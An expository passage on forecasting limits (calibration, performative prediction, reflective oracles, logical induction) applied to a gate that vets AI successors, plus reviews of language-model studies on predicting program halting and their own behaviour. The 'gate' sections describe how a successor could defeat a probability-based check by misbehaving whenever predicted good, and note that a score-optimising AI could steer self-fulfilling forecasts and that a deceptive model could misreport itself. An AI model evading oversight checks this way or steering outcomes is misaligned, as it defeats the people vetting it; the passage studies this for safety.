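The usual test for a series of forecasts is calibration. Of the days on which the forecaster says 30%, the lamp should come on for about 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Suppose the forecaster learns from the record by a simple rule. If the lamp has come on k times in n days, the next forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first ten days go like this:

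| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 44% | 50% | 45% |
| Lamp | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | on |

The lamp came on five times in ten days, so the average forecast of 46% was close to the actual frequency. But the lamp came on every time the forecast was below 50% and never when the forecast was 50%. This pattern continues as long as the forecaster uses this rule.

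No other fixed rule does better. When the forecast p is 50% or more, the lamp stays off, so the forecast is too high by p. When p is below 50%, the lamp comes on, so the forecast is too low by 1 − p. Each forecast therefore misses by at least 50 percentage points, and the misses for a given forecast value don't cancel because they are all in the same direction. The calibration error, which adds up the misses for each forecast value and then totals their sizes, is therefore at least half the number of days. In the table it is 5.4 over ten days.

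Philip Dawid and David Oakes published the original impossibility results in 1985. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), they proved that no deterministic algorithm can be calibrated against every sequence. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits Oakes with the first examples of sequences that defeat deterministic forecasters. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help a deterministic forecaster, because the lamp could calculate the forecast itself, as could a successor with a copy of A.

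### Forecasts chosen at random

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any sequence of outcomes. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, describe the setting as a game between a forecaster and an adversary. Each day the forecaster picks a probability and the adversary simultaneously picks the outcome. The adversary may also randomize, and it can see every earlier forecast and outcome. The only thing it can't see before choosing is the forecast randomly drawn for that day.

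A later proof by Sergiu Hart shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose at first that the forecaster knows the probability with which the adversary will choose "on" today, and rounds it to the nearest of N evenly spaced figures. Over T days, rounding adds an error of at most about T/N. Luck adds more. If the forecaster uses each figure on about T/N days, the number of "on" days for that figure typically strays from its expected value by about √(T/N). Over N figures this comes to

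N × √(T/N) = √(NT).

The two errors are equal, at T^(2/3) each, when N = T^(1/3). The minimax theorem of game theory removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the adversary's probability. Roughly, if the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy the adversary might use, it has one randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

Ignoring constant factors, the calibration error is about 100 days in 1,000 (10%) and about 10,000 days in a million (1%). The exponent 2/3 was not improved for over two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it in 2025 by an amount they did not specify. Dai and Fishelson give the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. Over a million days, this would reduce the error from 10,000 days to about 9,500, so the improvement matters more for theory than for practical forecasting.

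None of this helps with the lamp in the table, because that lamp reads the day's forecast before it acts. Gupta and Ramdas confirm in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) that calibration becomes impossible again if the adversary can see the forecaster's random choice. So if A forecasts B's behaviour, A's random choices help only if B has to act without knowing the forecast.

Gupta and Ramdas found another way to escape the diagonal argument, without random choices. The forecaster announces a narrow interval, and the judge scores the end closer to what happened. Suppose the forecaster alternates between "47% to 49%" and "49% to 51%", and the lamp responds to the middle of the interval. After "47% to 49%" the lamp comes on, and the judge scores the forecast as 49%. After "49% to 51%" it stays off, and the judge again scores 49%. The lamp therefore comes on for half of the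 days scored at 49%, which is nearly perfect calibration. This small concession is enough because the lamp defeats forecasts only through a sharp threshold, where forecasts of 49.9% and 50% produce opposite results.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without predicting well. If a lamp comes on every second day regardless of the forecast, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, even though the lamp is perfectly predictable. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* mentions a negative reading of the Foster–Vohra result, in which a meteorologist with no information can pass for an expert who knows the true process.

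### Forecasts that come true although people hear them

Economists have studied a milder form of the lamp's problem. A published forecast of a shortage may cause hoarding, and a forecast that one candidate will win may change how people vote. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, asked whether a public forecast can come true even though it changes what happens.

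*Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out an answer. Let R(x) be the outcome if the forecast is x, where both lie between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. Such an x always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly. Simon's argument uses a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis, the outcome on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The outcome for a forecast of 0 lies on or above the diagonal, and the outcome for a forecast of 1 lies on or below it. Since R is continuous, its graph joins these two points without a break, so it must meet the diagonal at some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

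A formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a case we can calculate. It models an election in which a confident forecast persuades some of the favourite's supporters to stay at home. Suppose the favourite would win with probability 5/6, or 83.3%, if nobody published a forecast. When a pollster publishes x, the probability becomes

R(x) = ψ × 0.5 + (1 − ψ) × 5/6, where ψ = 4(x − 0.5)².

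If the pollster publishes 83.3%, the true probability falls to 68.5%, and the forecast is wrong. If she publishes 75%, then ψ = 0.25 and R = 0.125 + 0.625 = 0.75, so the forecast is correct.

She might instead look for the correct forecast by repeatedly revising her own. Publishing 68.5% would raise the true probability to 78.8%, publishing 78.8% would lower it to 72.3%, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this endless series of corrections originally led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible. Here the corrections converge on 75%, but this doesn't always happen. If R(x) = 1 − x and she starts at 80%, she will alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would be correct. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, whether or not this method finds it.

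No forecast of the lamp can be correct because its response isn't continuous. R jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, so it never equals the forecast. If R instead fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 49% to 51%, a forecast of 50% would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone predict whether the lamp will come on.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the result rarely applies because real responses are rarely continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

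By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops the assumption of continuity and shows that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however forecasts influence them. Accuracy here means a strong form of calibration, so the guarantee concerns averages over many cases. A predictor can meet this standard and still do as badly as possible when its forecasts are scored against the outcomes they bring about. For example, forecasts could turn every election into a coin toss, and a pollster who always said 50% would then be perfectly calibrated.

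When several forecasts would come true, the forecaster also influences which of them does. Suppose a sound bank will survive unless its customers expect it to fail. A forecast of either a 1% or a 99% chance of failure might then be correct once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses how an AI model that optimises its expected score may choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best, which gives it an incentive to steer events. The paper suggests that repeatedly updating the model towards the outcome of its previous forecast could be safer. When that process settles, the forecast is honest, but which forecast it settles on depends on accidents such as the model's starting point.

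### An oracle that answers at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs that predict one another. It begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code, they can't both predict each other correctly, because whichever was going to lose would foresee it and switch.

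The proposed solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

Let M query the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite, returning 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If the oracle returns "yes" with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

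- If q is greater than 1/2, M returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always say "no", which would make q zero.
- If q is less than 1/2, M returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always say "yes", which would make q equal to 1.
- If q is exactly 1/2, M returns 1 exactly half the time. The rules then permit a random answer, and nothing is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1. It randomises only where the two probabilities are equal, which is where a definite answer would produce the diagonal contradiction. By asking the oracle about other values of p, anyone can learn that M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, but not what M will return next time. When programs use the oracle to choose their best actions against one another, they always play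 a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. At best, a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right values, without any sign that they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses oracles that can be approximated this way to construct players that approach an equilibrium even in a game whose rules they don't know. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, and finds that they can form consistent predictions of one another.

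Solomonoff induction is an idealised forecasting method that combines the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a version with a reflective oracle is calibrated on every sequence, even though its forecasts follow a fixed rule. This doesn't contradict Dawid and Oakes, because Kusum's test of calibration is more lenient than theirs. It can give some forecasts more weight than others, but the weight has to change gradually with the forecast, so the test can't separate 50% from a figure just below it.

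Suppose the lamp uses the same oracle to calculate this predictor's forecast, then does whichever thing the forecast makes less likely. Kusum's theorem implies that the forecasts approach 50%. If the forecast chance of the lamp coming on kept rising above 51%, the lamp would stay off on all those days, and the predictor would fail a test restricted to them. The predictor can therefore be calibrated about this lamp, but only by giving forecasts that become uninformative.

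Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle can do better on the parts of a sequence that follow a rule. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before, and an adversary picks the other bits. In the original version of Solomonoff induction, the adversary can use the predictor's forecasts to stop it from fully learning even this rule. With the reflective oracle, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct repeated bit approaches 1, whatever bits the adversary picks.

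### Betting on what programs will do

Ordinary probability theory has a difficulty with uncertainty about programs that it doesn't have with uncertainty about events such as elections. The output of a known program on a known input is a logical fact, and the laws of probability require the same certainty about every logical fact as about 1 + 1 = 2. But an agent that faces an unfamiliar program may need what *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls "graded confidence" about what the program will do before any proof is available.

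*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such confidence as a price. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents on day n means a probability of 70% on that day. A slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another while traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. The series of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

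Garrabrant's team gives an algorithm that produces these prices. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each a budget that limits its losses. On day n it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain over all days is less than a dollar. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond continuously to prices, which means the theorem behind Simon's drawing applies, now with one dimension for each sentence.

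Because easy profits are impossible, the prices have many good properties. If no quick method can predict digits far along in π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. If a quick procedure writes a series of programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches $1, even if each program takes far longer than n days to run. If none of the programs halts, but nobody can prove it, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for any computable f, however fast it grows.

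A logical inductor can put a price on sentences about its own prices, such as "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents." If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and the price is too low. If the price is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and the price is too high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no quick trader can tell which side it will fall on. Afterwards, anybody with enough computing power can recalculate the day's price and see whether the sentence was true. As with the lamp, the inductor has no useful advance knowledge of the answer, but its prices contain no error that a quick trader could exploit.

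This work comes closest to a system predicting its successor in its theorems about future beliefs. The probability a logical inductor gives a sentence today comes to match the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day, so it doesn't expect its opinions to drift in a known direction. It also trusts its later probabilities. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is at least 95%.

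The inductor should not always trust its later self. Suppose a sentence is true only if its own price on some later day is below 50 cents. Given that the later price will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is certainly false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self. The theorem allows for this by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. It applies to the same inductor at a later date, after more deduction and trading. If A and B were both logical inductors but B used a different algorithm, the theorem would not by itself show that A should trust B.

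### What the market costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of reasoning about logical facts. To find a day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another until one passes the test against every combination of true and false sentences. With 100 sentences, each list has 2^100 combinations to check, or about 10^30.

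Even with a faster algorithm, no program could calculate in advance how long the prices will take to become reliable. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price of any provable sentence stays within that margin of $1. To find out whether a sentence is provable, we could search for a proof and watch the price at the same time. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles somewhere below $1, so for a small enough margin we would eventually see it too low after the named day. We could then decide in finite time whether each sentence is provable, which is impossible for any formal system strong enough to describe programs.

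### A gate that uses probabilities

Suppose a gate accepts a successor B if a logical inductor assigns a probability of at least 99% to B behaving well. This could work well for ordinary successors once the inductor's probabilities, which are prices in a simulated market, have had time to settle. If B's good behaviour follows a pattern that a quick program can recognise, the price will reflect it. For example, if successors that edit the gate usually misbehave, a trader could profit by selling shares in their good behaviour, which would lower the price.

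But a successor can calculate the price too. Let the nth successor work out the price of "this successor behaves well" on day n, then behave well if the price is below 99 cents and misbehave otherwise. By the theorem about self-referring sentences, the price approaches 99 cents, and there are arbitrarily late stages at which very nearly 99% of the successors so far have behaved well. Suppose that at one such stage 9,900 of 10,000 successors have behaved well. The gate rejected all 9,900 because their prices were below its threshold, and it accepted the other 100, all of which misbehaved. The gate was therefore wrong about every successor, even though the probabilities were well calibrated.

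Random thresholds help if B can't see them. Suppose the gate draws a new threshold for each successor, at random between 98% and 100%, after B has fixed its behaviour. The price is so close to 99% that the gate accepts about half of the successors, almost regardless of which side of 99% the price fell on. Of the 10,000 successors, it accepts about 5,000, and only about 50 of those misbehave. Proposition 1 still holds, since the gate also rejects about half of the 9,900 that would have behaved well. So random thresholds can make the accepted successors good on average, but they can't make the gate reliable about any one of them. If a single bad successor could disable the gate, 50 would be far too many.

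## How well do present AI models predict programs and themselves?

A logical inductor is too slow to use, but anyone can ask a language model for a prediction. Researchers have measured how well these models predict whether a program will stop and how they themselves will answer a question. A few experiments also test forecasts of how a system will perform after it is changed.

### Will this program stop?

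Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a contest for software verification tools. About 66% of the programs stop on every input, and each of the others runs forever on at least one. The average length is about 6,000 tokens, and the longest program has nearly 97,000. A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown", and the team scored it by the contest's rules:

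| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | 2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

Under these penalties, answering "terminates" scores better on average than answering "unknown" only if the predictor is right more than 32 times in 34, or about 94% of the time.

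The team scored each model in two ways. One used a single answer per program, and the other took ten answers and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. Possible totals ranged from −50,064 to 4,079.

| Predictor | Single answer | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (contest winner) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (second in the contest) | 3,334 | – |
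| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (third in the contest) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With a vote over ten answers per program, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the contest. The weaker models gained most from the vote, because it turned many guesses that would have lost them points into "unknown". GPT-5's ten answers differed on only 3% of programs.

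The models were much worse at proving that a program runs forever. For example, a program might let x start at any whole number, then run a loop that adds 2 to x for as long as x is even. A valid proof describes a path that enters the loop with x even, adds 2, and returns to the start with x still even. When the models correctly answered "does not terminate", GPT-5's proof was valid in only 41.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 40.7%. Most of the rejected proofs had the right format but described a path that the checker could not confirm.

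Part of the difficulty came from the contest's format, which requires a graph of program states. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a condition on the inputs, such as "x is even". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time. On 40 others, whose conditions involved products or squares, it gave the exact condition 76.7% of the time. Most of its errors on these left out a restriction or covered only some of the inputs.

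Scores fell as programs got longer. Programs that GPT-5 wrongly predicted would terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with about 4,400 for those it correctly predicted would terminate. GPT-5 also often failed on programs that run several tasks at once, getting 15% of them wrong. The researchers do not claim that length itself causes the errors, since long programs also tend to be more complicated.

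The comparison with the contest tools is imperfect because the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on different hardware and sometimes produced ten answers. On the other hand, the contest accepts a proof if any of several checkers confirms it, and Sultan's team used only one. The programs are also public, so the models may have seen some in training. The team thinks memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming functions and variables did not lower the models' scores, but it ran that test on a different collection of programs.

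### Newer models with a checker

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues tested several of them in RAINFALL, the system in which a model proposes a ranking function and conventional software checks it. Out of 170 programs, GPT-5.5 produced a checked proof for 163, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 160. Qwen-Plus 3.6, the weakest of the five models, produced one for 138.

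These figures don't measure how far models have improved on the SV-COMP test, because this task is easier. Every program in the set terminates and has a single loop, and each model had up to six attempts. DeepSeek's model passed on 302 of the 358 programs at the first attempt, and the checker's feedback helped with another 31. Because the set contains no endless programs, the results also don't measure how often a newer model would call one safe.

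### A model trained to predict itself

The best-known test of whether language models can predict their own answers is *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In a typical question, the model saw the start of a sentence and predicted the second character of the reply it would give if asked to continue. If it would have written "Kingdom", the right answer was "i". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise it could have written the reply and read off the character.

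Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own recorded answers raised its accuracy at predicting them from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of question it had not met in training. A different model was then trained on the same examples. If the examples contained everything useful for the prediction, a stronger model should have done at least as well as the one it was predicting.

| Model whose answers were the target | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
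|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the difference can't simply come from one of them being more capable. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The researchers concluded that a model has "privileged access" to information about its own behaviour that an outsider can't get from examples. They suggest that the model works out its likely answer in its early layers and then extracts the requested property in later ones.

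After teaching GPT-4o to predict itself, they also changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So its self-predictions had partly kept up with the change, though most were still wrong.

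The method failed on longer tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their reply, the main character of a story they would write, or whether their film review would be favourable. Binder and colleagues think a single pass through the network may be enough to simulate a one-word answer but not a whole story. The models also had no special advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

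### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Later studies disagree, partly because they test different things. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This matches the result about changed answers in *Looking Inward*. Small models may also lack an ability that larger ones have, since GPT-3.5's advantage in the 2024 experiment was only 0.8 percentage points.

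*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low, and other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. The paper reports that models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, so they were probably relying on clues in the text. It also describes a study of 21 models whose judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than another model's.

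*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. In that study, one model explained its behaviour and a different model used the explanation to predict what the first would do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce none, had it too.

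Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting itself, it may not be observing its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. It also cites a 2024 test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would apply, and all of them did only slightly better than chance. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that training that gives a model a new preference may also store the fact that the model has it, so the model could report the preference without monitoring how it makes decisions.

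The review by Zhang and colleagues calls present abilities "quasi-introspection". It rates models' knowledge of their own abilities as partial, their prediction of their own behaviour as weak, their detection of their own errors as unreliable, and their use of self-knowledge to improve themselves as shallow. One reason is that a model's weights are far too large to fit in the text it can read at once, so it can't inspect a full description of itself. But the review compares models with a system that can simulate its own operation completely, which is more than a gate needs. A gate could also use an equally accurate outside model as the predictor, so the accuracy of the predictions matters more to it than whether a model has privileged access to itself.

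### When learning to predict changes the behaviour

Training a model to predict itself also changes the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured this with a score for how readily models agree with statements. Every model predicted its own score much better after training, but the training also changed the scores. Suppose a model agrees with 30% of statements, and we train it to report 30%. If the training lowers its agreement to 20%, its report is accurate only for the model as it was before training.

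Training changed Llama the most, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before. Gemma hardly changed, so its predictions nearly matched its behaviour after one round of training. Developers could measure a model's behaviour again after training and train it on the new figures, but the predictions and behaviour may never match, just as a pollster whose forecasts change the vote may never reach an accurate one by revising them.

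The study found another problem with measuring self-knowledge on DiscrimEval, a different test. Training made the models' descriptions of themselves more accurate, but it also made their behaviour more typical, so the average behaviour of other models predicted it better. The study had to subtract this effect to measure the gain in self-knowledge.

### Forecasting a modified system

In the experiments so far, a model describes itself after any change. Using a forecast to decide whether to accept a change requires making the forecast first, and few experiments have measured such forecasts. The closest are experiments with agents that edit the software around a language model, often called the harness, which includes its instructions, tools and memory.

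In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a coding agent's harness while the model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same. With every edit, the agent had to list the tasks it expected to fix and the tasks it might break. The next round of tests checked both lists, and the system reversed edits that failed. After ten rounds, the coding agent solved 77.0% of the 89 tasks in a benchmark, up from 69.7%. Part of that gain came from fitting the harness to the test, because the agent making the edits learned from the same 89 tasks. On a separate set of 500 tasks, the coding agent solved 75.6% with the new harness and 75.2% with the original, a difference of two tasks.

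The researchers describe the agent's predictions as "reliable for fixes but blind to regressions", where a regression is a task that worked before an edit and failed after it. This is probably because the agent chose its edits by studying records of failure, which show tasks it could fix but not tasks it might break. The researchers also found that the gains from individually helpful edits did not add up when the edits were combined, so separate forecasts for each edit can miss their combined effect. For a gate that has to prevent harm, predicting regressions matters more than predicting fixes.

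*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of prediction in 24 combinations of programming language and model. In 14 of them, the final harness matched or beat a widely used hand-made one on tasks that the agent had not used for its edits. The system does not depend on good forecasts. If the agent misjudges why a task failed, the edit usually falls short of the agent's prediction and the system reverses it, wasting one round. This works only if the edit can't damage the tests or the means of reversing it, so Lin's team stopped the agent from changing the test software, the test records or the model's settings.

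Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, description and code. The language models had to predict how the trained model's error or, in reinforcement learning, its reward would change over the rest of the run. The researchers scored each forecast for skill, where 0 means no improvement on repeating the last known value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

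| Type of run | Best language model | Best conventional curve-fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Error curves in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward curves in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

A skill of 0.66 means that if repeating the last value typically missed by 0.10, the model typically missed by about 0.034. All the methods did much worse on runs by hobbyists and others who had recorded few measurements. None could reliably predict which runs would fail.

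One of their tests is closer to the problem of vetting a successor. Zhao's team trained a group of models whose code included a change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early results could not reveal its effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs by their results. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. The pairs all came from a single group of runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments would be. The result shows that a model can sometimes predict the effect of a change from its description, but the prediction was about a training curve, not how the finished model would behave in use.

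*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a language model read a training dataset and predict how a model trained on it will behave, including on subjects that the data don't mention. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and point to a feature of the data. For example, "the model adopts a first-person voice with archaic phrasing" is specific enough, but "the model writes differently" is too vague.

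A successor may also be able to describe its new behaviour after training. Zhang and colleagues report two studies in which models did this without any training in self-description. In one, models that had become risk-seeking described themselves as risk-seeking. In the other, models that had become harmful through training rated themselves as more harmful, which matched their behaviour. The second study warns against relying on such reports, since a deceptive model could misreport itself. Because the reports come from B after its training, they can help a gate decide whether to use B but can't help A decide whether to create it.

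### Good averages and worst cases

GPT-5's high score on SV-COMP is consistent with the halting theorem. The theorem implies that every predictor fails on some programs, but it doesn't imply anything about how often people write them. The results suggest that a good predictor can be right about most programs of the kind in the contest.

One can still easily write a program that defeats a particular model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the diagonal program can call it in place of `halts`. That program would be only a few lines long, so its length would not be an obstacle for the model. Adding it to the 2,328 programs in the contest would barely change the model's average.

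The contest also excludes programs whose behaviour nobody has worked out, such as a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, because its organisers need to know the correct answer for every program. A model's average score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on open problems.

Even if a model judged all 2,328 programs correctly, and they were a random sample from a larger collection, we could conclude only with 95% confidence that its error rate on that collection was below about 0.13%, or one in 780. This bound applies only to programs chosen in the same way. A successor that an AI system has written and selected to pass the gate is not a random contest program, and the model's error rate on such successors could be much higher.

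A model's average accuracy matters less when a checker tests its proposals. In RAINFALL, a weak model proves results about fewer programs, but a wrong proposal can't produce a false verdict unless the checker is faulty. Self-predictions are harder to check. If a model predicts its answer to one question, we can ask the question and compare, but then we no longer need the prediction. If it predicts that it will never reveal a password, tests can refute the claim but not confirm it, as with a program that is supposed never to output X.
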